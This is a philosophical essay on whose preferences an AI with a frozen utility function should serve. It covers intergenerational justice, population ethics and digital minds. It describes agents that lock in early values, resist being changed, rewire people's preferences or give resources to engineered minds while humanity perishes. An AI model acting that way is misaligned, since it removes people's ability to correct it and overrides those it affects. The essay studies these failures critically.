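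People who live after everyone alive at T0 has died depend entirely on the concern of others. In his reply to Nanani, Robin Hanson asked why an AI should consider anyone's preferences except its builders', given that the builders may care about other people. If the concern of the living adequately represents the unborn, it is hard to see why the concern of a few programmers doesn't adequately represent everyone else alive. jimmy could answer that the builders need other people's cooperation, but the unborn have none to offer, so this answer protects the living and leaves later people still dependent on others' concern.

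U″ includes a living person's own utility even if everybody dislikes her, but it includes a later person's utility only if some present person cares about her. Suppose that the three present people care about twenty of the thirty later people and are indifferent to the other ten. While planning cities, the agent finds a way to raise the utility of each of the twenty from 10 to 11 by reducing that of each of the ten from 10 to 0. Each present person values the new plan at 220*a* and the old one at 200*a*, so the agent adopts the new plan. The twenty gain 20 in total and the ten lose 100, but U″ does not include the ten's loss.

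## The objection that one generation would bind all later ones

The plan that takes 100 from those ten people is permanent, so neither they nor anyone after them can vote it down. Someone could object to this for three reasons. First, T0 is an arbitrary date. Second, people born after it have no say. Third, whoever picks the date gains power over everyone else, which creates a motive to act first, or to shape the population and its opinions in advance. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others. Choosing T0 by lottery, for instance, would stop anyone from picking a date that suited them, but the date would still be arbitrary and later people would still have no say.

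### How much the date matters

The world has about 8.2 billion people. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* estimates that about 132 million are born and 62 million die each year, or roughly 360,000 births and 170,000 deaths a day. If an agent froze its utility function a day later, the list of people it served would differ by about half a million names. A year's delay would change the list by about 190 million names, equal to a little over 2% of the world's population.

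Delays this short usually barely change the total, though they matter when the sums are close, as in the wilderness example, where the fourth birth turns a tie into a lead for the cities. But over a century, almost the entire list changes.

The agent freezes its utility function early to prevent drift, but that doesn't explain why a child born a minute before T0 should count forever and one born a minute after it never should.

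Other arbitrary cut-offs bother us less. Someone who turns 18 the day after an election can't vote in it, and most people accept this because she can vote in the next one. People left out of U″ get no later chance. I think people object to the arbitrary cut-off mostly because it is permanent, since few people would object to an arbitrary starting date for a five-year plan.

There is also no natural boundary between one generation and the next. In a Crooked Timber post, the economist John Quiggin considered discounting welfare by 3% a year, with 25 years between generations. This values the lifetime welfare of people over 50 twice as highly as their children's and four times as highly as their grandchildren's, although all three generations may be alive at once. A commenter, James B. Shearer, objected that a 25-year-old has more life ahead of her than a 50-year-old, so her remaining years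 count for about one and a half times as much even after discounting. Another commenter, Watson Ladd, replied that Quiggin was comparing whole lifetimes. The older person's lifetime is discounted less because it began 25 years earlier.

U″ avoids this fault because it applies no discount of its own to anyone alive at T0. But Quiggin also concluded that we can't coherently separate current from future generations at any point. Many children alive today will still be alive in 2100, when they will share the world with people born in the 2090s. U″ has to divide these overlapping generations at T0. The people alive at T0 aren't a generation in any ordinary sense, since they range from infants to centenarians, and some of the people they bind will be their own younger brothers and sisters.

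### Laws that nobody can repeal

Having no say is a separate grievance, and early utilitarians took it seriously. Singer (2015) recounts that in 1809 Bentham started work on *The Book of Fallacies*, a catalogue of the bad arguments politicians used to block reforms. One was the appeal to irrevocable laws, in which a legislature rejects a proposal it thinks would do good, solely because an earlier legislature ruled out any such law forever. The Act of Union between England and Scotland, for example, requires every later sovereign to swear to maintain the established churches of both countries.

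Bentham first argues that legislators can find out what their own time needs but can only guess what the country will need in ten years. An irrevocable law therefore lets legislators who had to guess make a decision that later ones could make after learning the facts.

Even a much wiser earlier generation would have to care enough about its successors to study their interests as closely as they would themselves, and Bentham doubted that any generation loves the next one as much as the next one loves itself. He also argued that if the eighteenth century may bind the nineteenth, the nineteenth may bind the twentieth, until the living have nothing left to decide. He thought that even Caligula or Nero might do less harm than an unchangeable law, because a living tyrant sometimes relents out of kindness, prudence or whim, and nobody can appeal to a dead one.

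He also distrusted the people who use this argument. People can defend a good law on its merits, so they will mostly appeal to a law's permanence when that law is doing harm.

The point about knowledge is weaker against U″ than against a law, because U″ fixes only an aim and the agent can keep learning. Bentham's point about love applies more directly, since U″ protects later people only as far as people at T0 care about them. His suspicion also has a close parallel here, because a freeze changes the outcome only where later people would have chosen differently.

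Bentham could also be reassured that dead legislators have no physical power over anyone. An irrevocable law works only if the living believe that it binds them, so they are free once they see through the fallacy. A powerful agent with U″ would remove that reassurance, because it would still serve the people of T0 and could go on enforcing their preferences against people who had seen through the fallacy long ago.

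### Jefferson's nineteen years

Bentham opposed permanent laws without saying how long a law may properly last. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, Jefferson tried to calculate this from mortality tables. He believed that nobody had yet asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. In *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, Sloan (1993) considers much of the letter commonplace for its time, because natural law writers had insisted since at least the seventeenth century that the earth is a common stock for people to live on.

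Jefferson started from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something and take what it produces without owning it. He argued that when a man dies, his land goes back to society, and his heirs or creditors receive it only because society's laws give it to them. A man therefore has no natural right to burden the land with debts after his death. If he did, he could use up its produce for several generations, and the land would belong to the dead.

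Jefferson then applied this to everyone together. He imagined a generation whose members are all born on the same day, all come of age at 21, and all die 34 years later. At 21 they may take on debts that last 34 years, and at 54 only debts that last one year. Real populations change daily, so he proposed that a commitment should lapse once more than half of the adults who were alive when it was made have died. To find out how long this takes, he used the French naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths:

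- If 23,994 people are born every year and die at the ages in the table, the population stays at 617,703.
- Of these, 348,417 are over 21.
- Half of those adults will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years.

In a population of constant size, this is also when people who have come of age since the decision make up half of all adults. Longer lives would lengthen the term. If everyone lived to exactly 80 and births held steady, the term would be 29 and a half years.

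Jefferson concluded that every constitution and every law expires after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force, and not of right". In one of his examples, Louis XV's generation borrows from Genoa, pays no interest for 19 years, and promises 12⅝% a year forever after that. This gives the lenders a normal 5% return, because at that rate an unpaid debt of 100 grows to about 253 in 19 years, and 5% of 253 is about 12.6. The borrowers spend the money on food and drink and leave their successors to pay. A freeze can likewise give the people who decide on it what they want and leave the burden to people who don't exist yet.

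He also considered the reply that a law does no harm if later people can repeal it. He answered that repeal is much harder than it sounds, because the people can't all assemble, their representation is unequal, their representatives can be bribed, and factions take over public councils. Letting a law lapse is easier than gathering the votes to remove it. He could hardly have accepted U″, which provides no power of repeal, if he found even an ordinary one inadequate.

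### What later people inherit

*Jefferson and Madison Letters* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2025) describes how Madison and Jefferson disagreed fundamentally about how long a constitution should last. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of 4 February 1790, Madison accepted that the earth is nature's gift to the living, but only in its natural state. He argued that the living owe something in return for the fields the dead drained and the roads they built, because they benefit from that work. Some debts, he added, also benefit people not yet born. A country that borrows to repel an invasion spares many generations the effects of conquest, and may need more than 19 years to repay the loan. Madison thought the American debt of his own time might be of this kind.

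Madison's test was that the living should not owe more than the dead had advanced to them. An AI that serves the people of T0 might pass this test. If it cured most diseases on their behalf and later people kept the cures, the thirty could be far better off than with no AI, even without their cities. But such a debt has a definite size, and people who repay it owe nothing more. The test could justify asking the thirty to give up something in return for what they inherit, but it is hard to see how it could justify asking them to give up every future decision.

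Madison also defended stability because he expected that a government that had to be renewed on a fixed date would lose the respect that comes with age, stir up factions, and risk a period with no government. Letting ordinary laws expire would be worse, because most property rights depend on them. As the expiry date approached, property would lose value, people would have less reason to work steadily, and those who wanted to restore the old rules would fight those who wanted new ones. These are good reasons for laws to continue by default, but not for making them impossible to change.

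Madison needed to explain why continuing laws bind people who never voted for them. He relied on tacit assent, which we may infer when nobody expresses dissent. He pointed out that majority rule also depends on tacit assent, because otherwise each person who came of age would have to agree expressly before a majority could bind her. The need for tacit assent is a serious problem for Jefferson, because his 19-year laws would also bind people who come of age in the second year.

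Tacit assent can't justify a freeze, however. Silence is evidence of assent only if speaking up could make a difference, and under U″ it makes none. In any case, the thirty aren't silent, since they want cities and can say so.

Madison agreed with Jefferson's principle in part. He would have been glad to see the United States adopt it to limit "unjust or unnecessary burdens" that the living might place on later generations.

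### Mill's limited term

John Stuart Mill considered a smaller version of the problem, in which a donor leaves land or money for a school or hospital with instructions for its use. His *Corporation and Church Property* (1833) defended Parliament's right to redirect old endowments, and by the time he published *Endowments* in 1869, he thought that view had nearly won. He dismissed as superstition the idea that someone who owned a field five hundred years ago could decide its use for as long as Britain lasted. English law already limited an owner's power to tie up property for private heirs to about one generation, so he saw no reason to obey a donor for centuries merely because the purpose was religious or charitable.

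But Mill was now more worried about the opposite mistake, made by reformers who wanted to ban private gifts to public causes unless an official body controlled them. He replied that improvement requires variety, that minorities need institutions the majority wouldn't fund, and that people can judge an experiment only after it has had time to run. The state should therefore follow a donor's instructions for as long as an individual can reasonably foresee, perhaps a fixed term of fifty or a hundred years. After that, it could change the purpose entirely. During the term, it should step in only to prevent a clear public harm. For example, if a bequest for handing out money at random was impoverishing a neighbourhood, the state might spend the money on a school for the same sort of people.

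The Spectator replied on 3 April 1869 that thirty to forty years would be long enough, since many schemes are doomed from the beginning and survive only because the public puts up with them.

Mill opposed perpetual control but would still give the dead considerable authority for a time. His reasons for allowing this don't apply to U″. An endowment is one experiment among many, and the donor pays for it. A sufficiently powerful agent with U″ would apply a single standard to everything, so there would be no rival institutions to compare it with and no date on which to judge the results.

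### Burke, and the impossibility of leaving no mark

Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) contains the best-known defence of obligations between generations. Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born, because its aims take many generations to achieve. He also defended a promise that Parliament made in 1689 on behalf of its heirs and posterity forever, so he thought one generation could legitimately bind later ones in some cases.

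Burke's partnership between generations is a poor model for U″. He was criticising people who treat their inheritance as entirely theirs to use as they like, without regard for their ancestors or descendants. U″ puts everyone alive at T0 in that position, because it leaves out the preferences of people who died the day before or were born the day after.

A better reply for freezing is that nobody can avoid shaping the future. Even if the agent never freezes anything, people will still build roads and run schools, which will affect who is born and what they grow up to want. People who leave the decision to later generations therefore still influence who makes it and what those people prefer.

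This is true, so the complaint about having no say can't be a demand that earlier generations have no influence. But influence is different from control. If the three raise the thirty to love wilderness, some of the thirty may later change their minds and build on the land. After a freeze, changing their minds would have no effect on what happens to the land.

Page (1982), in *Intergenerational Justice as Opportunity*, compares each generation to a guest who borrows a friend's house for a month. Before leaving, she replaces the food she has eaten and mows the lawn. She could have let the house run down and left some money, but she thinks it isn't hers to use up. Page argued that each generation should treat essential resources the same way. He contrasted this with standard economic models, which use today's preferences to pick a plan for all time, although people's interests will have changed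 in ten or fifteen years. In the wilderness example, the three could enjoy the land while they live and leave it in a condition that influences the thirty but still lets them decide.

Some choices are permanent even without a freeze. A generation that drives a species to extinction has made that choice for everyone after it. Freezing the agent's utility function extends that permanence from particular losses to everything the agent controls.

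### A change of opinion about marriage

Opinion can change enormously within one lifetime. Gallup has asked Americans since 1958 whether they approve of marriage between Black and white people. Its 2021 report, *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%*, shows approval rising from 4% in 1958 to 20% in 1968, 48% in 1991 and 94% in 2021.

An agent that froze Americans' preferences in 1958 would have permanently followed the preferences behind that 4%. It might not have banned such marriages, because U″ counts how strongly people feel. Suppose that in a group of a hundred people, ninety-six value a ban at 1 each and four value the freedom to marry at 20 each. The ban wins by 96 to 80. If the four value the freedom at 30 each, it wins by 120 to 96. The law for every later couple would have depended on how strongly a few people felt in 1958.

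U″ would also have ignored any later change in the preferences of people alive in 1958, so even the people it served couldn't have corrected it.

This example will persuade only people who think the change was an improvement. Someone who thinks Americans were right in 1958 would see the freeze as a safeguard the country lacked. People who welcome the change might even see the example as a reason to freeze now, in case opinion moves back. For them, it is an argument against freezing only if they also suspect that some of today's majority opinions are as mistaken as the one in 1958, but don't know which.

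### Picking the date

The Gallup figures also show that whoever chooses T0 has a lot of power. By choosing 1958 or 2021, they could strongly influence what the agent did about marriage without changing the rule's wording.

People who expected a freeze would therefore try to prepare for it. Suppose that shortly before T0 there are three adults who want wilderness and four who want cities, and that each values their preferred use of the land at 10. Cities lead by 40 to 30. The wilderness side wins by 50 to 40 if it raises two children who are old enough by T0 to share its view, by 40 to 30 if it converts one opponent, and by 30 to 20 if it kills two. Parties also try to win people over before elections, but the losers can try again in a few years. After T0 they can't, so the last campaign decides everything that later campaigns would have decided.

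After a freeze at T0, the agent can't raise its score by replacing people or changing their minds, but the people around it have a motive to do both beforehand.

Groups able to lock in an agent's utility function also have a reason to hurry. Suppose there are two such groups, and each values a successful lock-in of its own choice at 1 and anything else at 0. A lock-in this year has an 80% chance of working as intended, and another year of checking would raise this to 98%. If both groups wait and then toss a coin for who goes first, each can expect 0.49. If both rush and are equally likely to win, each can expect 0.40. If one rushes while the other waits, the first can expect 0.80 and the other gets nothing. Each group therefore does better by rushing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both waited, and an error made in the rush could be permanent.

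One remedy is to put T0 in the past. Nobody can now add voters to the population of 2020 or convert the people who were alive then, so the motive to shape the population disappears. Someone would still have to choose the date, but a lottery among past dates could settle that. Neither a past date nor a lottery gives later people a say. The designers would also have to impose the date before the agent could rewrite itself, because an agent with U′ would prefer today's date if it were free to choose.

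## Counting everyone who ever lives

Choosing T0 by lottery from past dates would stop people from preparing for it, but the agent would still serve one date's population and ignore everyone born later. The obvious alternative is U, which has no T0 and counts every preference equally, no matter when the person who holds it lives.

An agent with U does not need to freeze its utility function, because its aim is permanent from the start. In the wilderness example, it ranks the cities (Q) above the wilderness (P) by 300 to 30 at every date. Its sum always gives the thirty their full weight, because it includes people not yet born and people who have died.

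### Why a date of birth shouldn't matter

Most utilitarians find it natural to count everyone who ever lives, because they think nobody's interests count for more than anyone else's. In *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, the philosopher John Broome describes a strong consensus against pure discounting, which gives a person's well-being less value merely because she lives later. He is writing about well-being, but the same reasoning applies to preferences.

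Broome admits that the appeal to impartiality is weaker than it first seems. Most of us think a parent may care more about her own children than about strangers. If closeness can matter in a family, perhaps closeness in time can matter too, as the economist Kenneth Arrow argued.

Broome answers that a preference for nearby lives causes problems whether its weights stay the same at every date or move with the present. If they stay the same, later lives always count for less than earlier ones. At a discount rate of 1% a year, someone born 300 years ago would count for about twenty times as much as someone born today, and Broome doubts that anyone would accept this. If the weights move with the present, a government in 2020 could rightly adopt a policy while knowing that in 2023, after some births and deaths, it would rightly judge the policy to have been wrong. U′ has this fault. A parent's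 partiality doesn't, because a parent has a single point of view, while a government occupies a series of them.

*Intertemporal Social Evaluation* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2005) gives a different argument against discounting later lives. Suppose a woman could be born early, with a utility of 9.5, or late, with a utility of 10, and a late birth reduces the weight of her utility by 10%. The late birth then scores only 9, so the rule recommends the early one, although she is worse off and nobody gains. Broome doesn't find a similar argument very powerful, since anyone willing to discount later lives would probably accept this odd consequence as well. His objection about the government is harder to dismiss.

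Giving everyone equal weight can also demand large sacrifices from present people, because their investments may benefit many later generations. Broome notes that utilitarian calculations can require them to give up most of their income. Since later people will probably be richer, the relatively poor would be sacrificing for the relatively rich. He thinks we can reduce this demand by giving priority to people who are worse off, without discounting anyone for living late.

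### The agent chooses whose preferences there will be

Which people ever live depends on what people do now. As Broome explains, who a person is depends on the sperm and egg she came from. A carbon tax changes where people travel, whom they meet and when they have children, so within a few generations everyone alive would be a different person from those who would have lived without it.

If P and Q were the only options, this wouldn't matter much. The same thirty people would exist and want cities either way, and Q would win because they outnumber the other three. But the agent can also choose R, with its 1,000 engineered people and its score of 10,000. Choosing R also determines whose preferences are counted, so R wins even though it gives nothing to any of the thirty-three people who would otherwise have lived.

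R is a mild case. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider minds that run on computers and could multiply as quickly as someone could build the hardware. Designers could give these minds preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. The minds might also need very little energy. In one of the paper's illustrations, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month runs ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

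A utilitarian could refuse to count silly preferences. Some philosophers exclude the wishes of a man obsessed with counting blades of grass, and others count only preferences that a person endorses on reflection. Shulman and Bostrom think designers could satisfy most such rules by building minds that want friendship, knowledge and achievement, fully endorse wanting them, and get all three in a virtual world using few resources.

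Designers might also give minds very strong preferences. Whether it makes sense to call one mind's preferences stronger than another's depends on how we put their utilities on a common scale. Some methods give every agent equal influence, which mostly prevents one mind from outvoting a city by wanting something a million times as much. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that these methods may give a digital thermostat as much say as a person. Equal influence also doesn't stop a group from gaining influence by being large, since the 1,000 people in R each have a preference worth 10, the same as everybody else's.

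niplav (2023) describes a version that needs only genetics. If parents could select embryos for a strong desire to have been born, a preference utilitarian who counts possible people would have a reason to fill the world with such people as fast as possible. They might not enjoy their lives much, since wanting to exist and being happy are different things. And the being that most strongly prefers to exist might look nothing like a person.

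Shulman and Bostrom conclude that once such minds exist, a simple utilitarian should give them all resources and let humanity perish if it is no longer useful. They themselves prefer a compromise in which humans keep, for example, 0.01% of the resources, which could make humans enormously rich in a world that digital minds had enriched. U would rank that compromise slightly below giving the new minds everything. The reasons for choosing it, such as doubt about the moral theory or a wish to avoid conflict, have to come from outside U.

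### Changing the people who already exist

An agent can also raise its score without creating anyone. Alexandra Zinke argues in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that changing someone's preferences is sometimes the right way to satisfy them. A teenager called Ann longs to be a pop star but sings terribly. Lessons won't help, so her parents do well to interest her in painting or sport. Years later, Ann wants a honeymoon in the mountains and her husband wants one by the sea. They want to go together and can afford only one trip, so a friend does some good by getting one of them to like the other's plan.

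These cases seem harmless, but Zinke then imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes her want whatever is already the case as strongly as possible. For example, if the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she passionately wants it to be even. If preference satisfaction is all that matters, everyone ought to plug into the machine and plug in everyone else.

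Some commenters on Wei Dai's post were fairly relaxed about outcomes of this kind. Hal Finney, who had pointed to the limits of persuasion, thought the result wouldn't be a disaster. Wei Dai replied that if there are such limits, the AI would modify people physically instead. John_Maxwell called contentment by persuasion "pretty satisfactory". He said his life was unimaginably better than a peasant's in the 1400s, yet he was only occasionally ecstatic, so he doubted that another leap in living standards would change much. denisbider observed that Buddhism recommends something similar.

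These commenters accepted a change of outlook, which is much less than U permits. None of them defended killing everyone and creating people who are easier to please. ChristianKl, discussing machines that stimulate pleasure directly, distinguished between people choosing such a life and a clever AI choosing it for them. Under U, this difference matters only if people have preferences about who chooses.

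Kutta replied that they do. If people prefer that nobody adjust their preferences to fit the world, adjusting them leaves that preference unsatisfied, so the agent can change people only as much as they currently want to be changed. Some everyday evidence for this comes from mattnewport, who noted that he saw many more books about losing weight and managing money than about learning to be satisfied with being fat or poor.

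Zinke rejects this objection. If Ann wants to be a pop star and also wants nobody to interfere with that wish, the agent should remove the second preference before changing the first. By then she no longer minds the interference, so the agent violates no preference of hers.

This answer is too quick. Ann wanted nobody to change her ambition, and somebody did. By Zinke's definition of satisfaction, removing her objection beforehand doesn't satisfy it. The order of the two steps can matter only if a preference stops counting once its holder has lost it. Whether it does is a separate question about how to weigh past desires.

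Even if lost preferences count, they only weigh against altering people and can be outweighed. Suppose the agent builds the cities and could change the three people's tastes so that they love the cities. Each of the three has a preference, worth 15, that nobody alter her tastes.

- **Leave them alone:** The thirty contribute 300 and the three contribute 45, for a total of 345.
- **Make them love cities at 10 each:** The total is 330, so the agent leaves them alone.
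- **Make them love cities at 100 each:** The total is 600, so the agent rewires them.

Kutta's reply also can't protect people who don't exist yet. If the agent engineers the thirty to love the wilderness before they have any preferences, it violates nobody's wish to be left alone and still gets its 330.

Zinke agrees that the machine is a serious problem and tries out a rule that the agent should satisfy people's actual preferences first and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. This would keep Ann out of the machine while letting her parents steer her away from singing. But it doesn't settle the wilderness case. The three and the thirty want incompatible things, as the honeymooners do, so the rule permits the agent to change either group's preferences. The rule also doesn't specify whose preferences count as "actual". If they are the preferences of people alive now, the rule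 will drift as U′ does.

Her deeper worry is that a preference utilitarian can't justify such a rule. The natural justification is that people should shape their own preferences, but a theory that values only satisfying preferences gives no obvious reason to value this.

### Counting people who will exist anyway

In *Practical Ethics* (1979), the philosopher Peter Singer described what he called the prior-existence view, which counts only those who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide. On this view, we should make people's lives go well, but adding more people with good lives does no good in itself.

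When P, Q and R are all available, the thirty don't count, because they exist only if the agent doesn't choose R. The 1,000 don't count either, so only the three are left, and P wins by 30 to 0. If R becomes impossible, the thirty will exist under either remaining option, so they count, and Q beats P by 300 to 30. Removing R reverses the agent's choice between P and Q, even though the agent was never going to choose R.

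The view also reintroduces drift. If an agent picks P while R is available, the thirty will already exist once they are born and will therefore count, so the agent will then prefer Q. An agent that can foresee this has the earlier reason to freeze its utility function before the births.

Broome's point about identity makes the problem worse. If almost any policy changes who will be born, then after a few generations there will be hardly anyone who would have existed whatever we decided, so the prior-existence view comes close to counting only the living. Shulman and Bostrom note that on strict views of this kind, we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. On such views, there is also nothing wrong with creating people who will be miserable, unless we add a special rule against it.

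The same idea can apply to single desires. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, discusses Brian Barry's distinction between satisfying the desires people already have and creating new desires and satisfying those. Someone who values only satisfying existing desires would give the agent no credit for the rewired three's love of cities. But she must still decide which desires count as existing, and an agent that can influence upbringing can change which ones do.

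### Counting only what goes wrong

Singer later proposed a different model, a moral ledger in which creating a preference adds a debit and satisfying it cancels that debit. A new person whose every preference is satisfied therefore leaves the balance unchanged. This explains why it is wrong to kill people in order to replace them, because the victims' unsatisfied preferences remain as debits that the replacements' happy lives can't cancel.

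Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defends the same idea under the name antifrustrationism. He assumes that the goodness of a world depends only on whether its preferences are satisfied or frustrated, and argues that a satisfied preference and no preference are equally good, other things being equal. In a line quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*, he writes that "we don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." On this view, giving Ann a passion for an even number of fish would do her no good, even if it were satisfied.

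To run this on the example, we score a satisfied preference at 0 and a frustrated one at minus 10.

- **P:** The thirty don't get their cities, so P scores minus 300.
- **Q:** The three lose their wilderness, so Q scores minus 30.
- **R:** The three lose their wilderness again. The 1,000 are content but add nothing, and the thirty never exist, so R also scores minus 30.
- **P with no successors:** The three keep their wilderness and nobody comes after them. No preference is frustrated, so the score is 0.

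The repair removes the huge bonus for R. But it ranks P with no successors above all three futures, so the agent would look after the three very well and prevent them from having descendants.

The same problem arises with other numbers. Suppose a thousand people could live in a world that gave each of them 9.9 of the 10 units they wanted. Their total score would be minus 100, so the ledger implies that it would be better if none of them had ever existed. Singer saw that the ledger counts against having a child even if she will get nearly everything she wants, which is more than most people get.

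An antifrustrationist can reply that living people usually want others to come after them. If the three want successors, a future without any frustrates that wish. Once the wish is worth more than 10 to each of them, P with no successors scores below minus 30, and Q ranks higher. But then whether later people exist depends entirely on what earlier people want, as it does under U″. The wish must also be stronger the more later people there are, because each of them will have some disappointments.

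Antifrustrationism also discourages alteration less than we might hope. An agent that keeps the wilderness and engineers the thirty to like it scores 0, the same as if it had left no successors. The agent gets no bonus for engineering their contentment, but it still avoids the penalty for frustrating their preferences.

### Charging for each extra person

A compromise is to let new people add to the score only if their lives are good enough. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson have also defended this approach, and Broome gives their formula. Applied to preferences, it is:

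**value of a history = the sum of (uᵢ − c) over everyone who ever lives,**

where c is the critical level. Adding a person with a utility of exactly c makes no difference. Adding someone above it improves the world, and adding someone below it makes the world worse.

The formula is best known as a response to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a huge number of barely worthwhile lives is better than a smaller number of excellent ones. U implies a version of this. A population of 3,001 people who each get only 0.1 of what they want scores 300.1, slightly more than Q. With a critical level of 1, each of those people lowers the total by 0.9, so Q scores far higher.

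Engineered people, however, get everything they want, so they are more than barely satisfied. The table compares the views and includes a future in which the agent keeps the wilderness and engineers the thirty to love it.

| View | P | Q | R | P with no successors | P with engineered successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 30 | 300 | 10,000 | 30 | 330 |
| Prior existence, all five available | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
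| Antifrustrationism | −300 | −30 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| Critical level of 5 | −135 | 135 | 4,985 | 15 | 165 |
| Critical level of 10 | −300 | −30 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| Critical level of 12 | −366 | −96 | −2,036 | −6 | −66 |

No critical level makes Q the best of the five futures. R beats Q at every level below 10, which is the most that anyone in the example can get. To keep R from beating Q, we have to set the level so high that even a completely satisfied person adds nothing. But at any level above 9, leaving no successors beats Q. Q also loses to the future with engineered successors in every row. Those two futures contain the same number of people, so subtracting the critical level for each person lowers both totals equally.

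Very strong preferences cause further trouble. If the 1,000 had preferences worth 20 each, a critical level of 10 would no longer stop R, because each would still add 10. The level would have to rise whenever designers found a way to give minds stronger preferences.

Averaging instead of adding doesn't help either. P with no successors averages 10 per person, R about 9.97 and Q about 9.1. Broome also objects that averaging would make the value of having a child today depend on how well people lived in the Stone Age.

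The rows for antifrustrationism and a critical level of 10 are identical, which shows that the views disagree about where to set zero on a person's utility function. The function has no natural zero, so we can score her satisfied preference at 10 and her frustrated one at 0, or use 0 and minus 10. Switching to the lower scores reduces the total by 10 for every person who exists, which can change the ranking of futures only if the number of people varies. With the lower scores, U is the same as antifrustrationism, at least in this example.

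A utilitarian who wants to count everyone has to say how a person's getting what she wants compares with her never existing. We can't settle this from the person's preferences, because they are the same whichever scale we use to measure their satisfaction. Broome faces the same difficulty with well-being, and thinks there may be no single level at which adding someone is neutral, only a range within which it is neither better nor worse.

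### Counting well-being instead

Perhaps preferences are the wrong thing to count. Singer eventually gave up preference utilitarianism, and in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defended the hedonistic utilitarianism of the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. On this view, what matters is how much pleasure and suffering there is, no matter who feels it or when they live.

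An agent with this aim adds up pleasure and subtracts suffering over the whole history. Its function doesn't refer to "now" or to any particular generation, so it is the same at every date. U has that advantage too, but a hedonist can ignore the most absurd ways of raising U. A digital mind that wants fourteen stars to exist and feels nothing when they do adds nothing to the hedonist's total. People who strongly want to have been born but don't enjoy their lives get no extra weight for that preference.

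The comparison changes if the engineered people enjoy their lives. Shulman and Bostrom point out that hunger, boredom and tolerance limit human pleasures but need not limit those of digital minds. They also suggest that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, and no single meal can improve them nearly as much. Designers could build minds whose pleasures are as intense as the worst human pains. If each of the 1,000 people in R enjoys life at 10 and each of the thirty would have enjoyed the cities at 6, the later populations contribute 10,000 and 180, and R again has the higher total.

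Other theories of well-being face a similar problem. A theory might give value to knowledge, friendship and achievement as well as pleasure, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could have far more of each than any human.

Broome also raises a difficulty about hedonism's zero. If only experiences matter, a life with no good or bad experiences, such as one spent entirely in a coma, is neither better nor worse than no life. Adding someone whose only experience was one brief moment of pleasure would then improve the world. Hedonism does fix a zero, which preferences couldn't do, but Broome thinks this zero is easy to doubt. It also leads to the repugnant conclusion.

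Counting well-being may also mean overriding what later people want. Suppose the thirty want cities but would enjoy life more near the wilderness, at 8 each instead of 6. The agent keeps the wilderness, because 240 is more than 180. Even if annoyance at this lowers each person's enjoyment by 1, the total is still 210. Their objection counts only through the enjoyment they lose. A hedonist can reply that people often misjudge what will make them happy, and that the thirty may be grateful later. Sometimes they will be, but the theory gives the same answer if they never are. U″ at least gives somebody what they wanted, whereas an agent that maximises pleasure could choose a use for the land that neither the three nor the thirty asked for.

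The function might also be wrong. Like any realistic agent with a fixed function, this one would resist being changed by people who came to think that knowledge matters too, or that pleasure matters less than hedonists believe. Although the function doesn't refer to any particular generation, some generation has to write it, and an error in that generation's moral theory would bind everyone afterwards. Singer defended preference utilitarianism for decades before he changed his mind. An agent built to follow his earlier view would have gone on maximising preference satisfaction long after he stopped believing in it.

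## Bargaining with past, future and possible people

In the wilderness example, an agent with U can decide whose preferences count by deciding who will exist. It would lose that power if its utility function counted everyone who could exist, because the same people would then count on every date and in every history. Robin Hanson's approach counts all these possible people. Wei Dai thought it might work, although nobody had written out the details.

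In *Dealism, Futarchy, and Hypocrisy*, Hanson describes a view he calls dealism, which treats arguments about policy as attempts by people to get what they want with the help of shared advisers. A useful adviser points people towards the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can get more of what they want without someone else getting less.

The wilderness (P) and the cities (Q) are both on the frontier, because the three present people would lose from a move to Q and the thirty later people would lose from a move back. An adviser could warn everyone against flooding the land, an outcome that pleases nobody, but couldn't choose between P and Q. Hanson accepts that choosing a point on the frontier remains a zero-sum part of any negotiation.

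Hanson, commenting on Wei Dai's post, called dealism his version of utilitarianism. In *Dealism, Futarchy, and Hypocrisy* he distinguishes it from preference utilitarianism because dealism doesn't claim that giving people more of what they want is morally right. We can therefore use dealism to work out what the parties might agree to, but not whether a freeze would be right.

### Who belongs in the deal

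Hanson argued for the widest scope on the grounds that any narrower one may be a slippery slope. The options range from a dictator enforcing his own passing preferences to giving some weight to every creature that has existed or could exist. If the builders of an AI drop possible creatures, they may go on to drop future ones, then animals, then people with low IQs or the wrong values, until only they and their friends remain. He asked what other principle could separate the creatures who count from those who don't.

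One possible reason to include future people but not merely possible people is that future people will have to live with the result. This reason doesn't exclude any animals or living people, but it leaves the agent free to choose who the future people will be, so U's problem remains.

Hanson defends the same scope for economics in *Efficient Isn't Moral*. Tyler Cowen, another economist, had objected that if the dead counted, so would their preferences for racist or undemocratic outcomes. Hanson replied that economic efficiency is a tool for finding deals that tend to get everyone more of what they want, and that it achieves moral outcomes only when people want them. He would count the wants of racists, slave owners, robots, animals, and people who may never exist. He would also count people's desire to avoid being morally offended, which he expects to be strong enough to stop racists from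 getting much.

He also thinks a deal should count people's preferences even if they will never see them satisfied. Donors to Africa, for example, want to help real Africans, so they wouldn't trust an adviser who aimed only to make donors feel satisfied.

### Why equal weights cancel out

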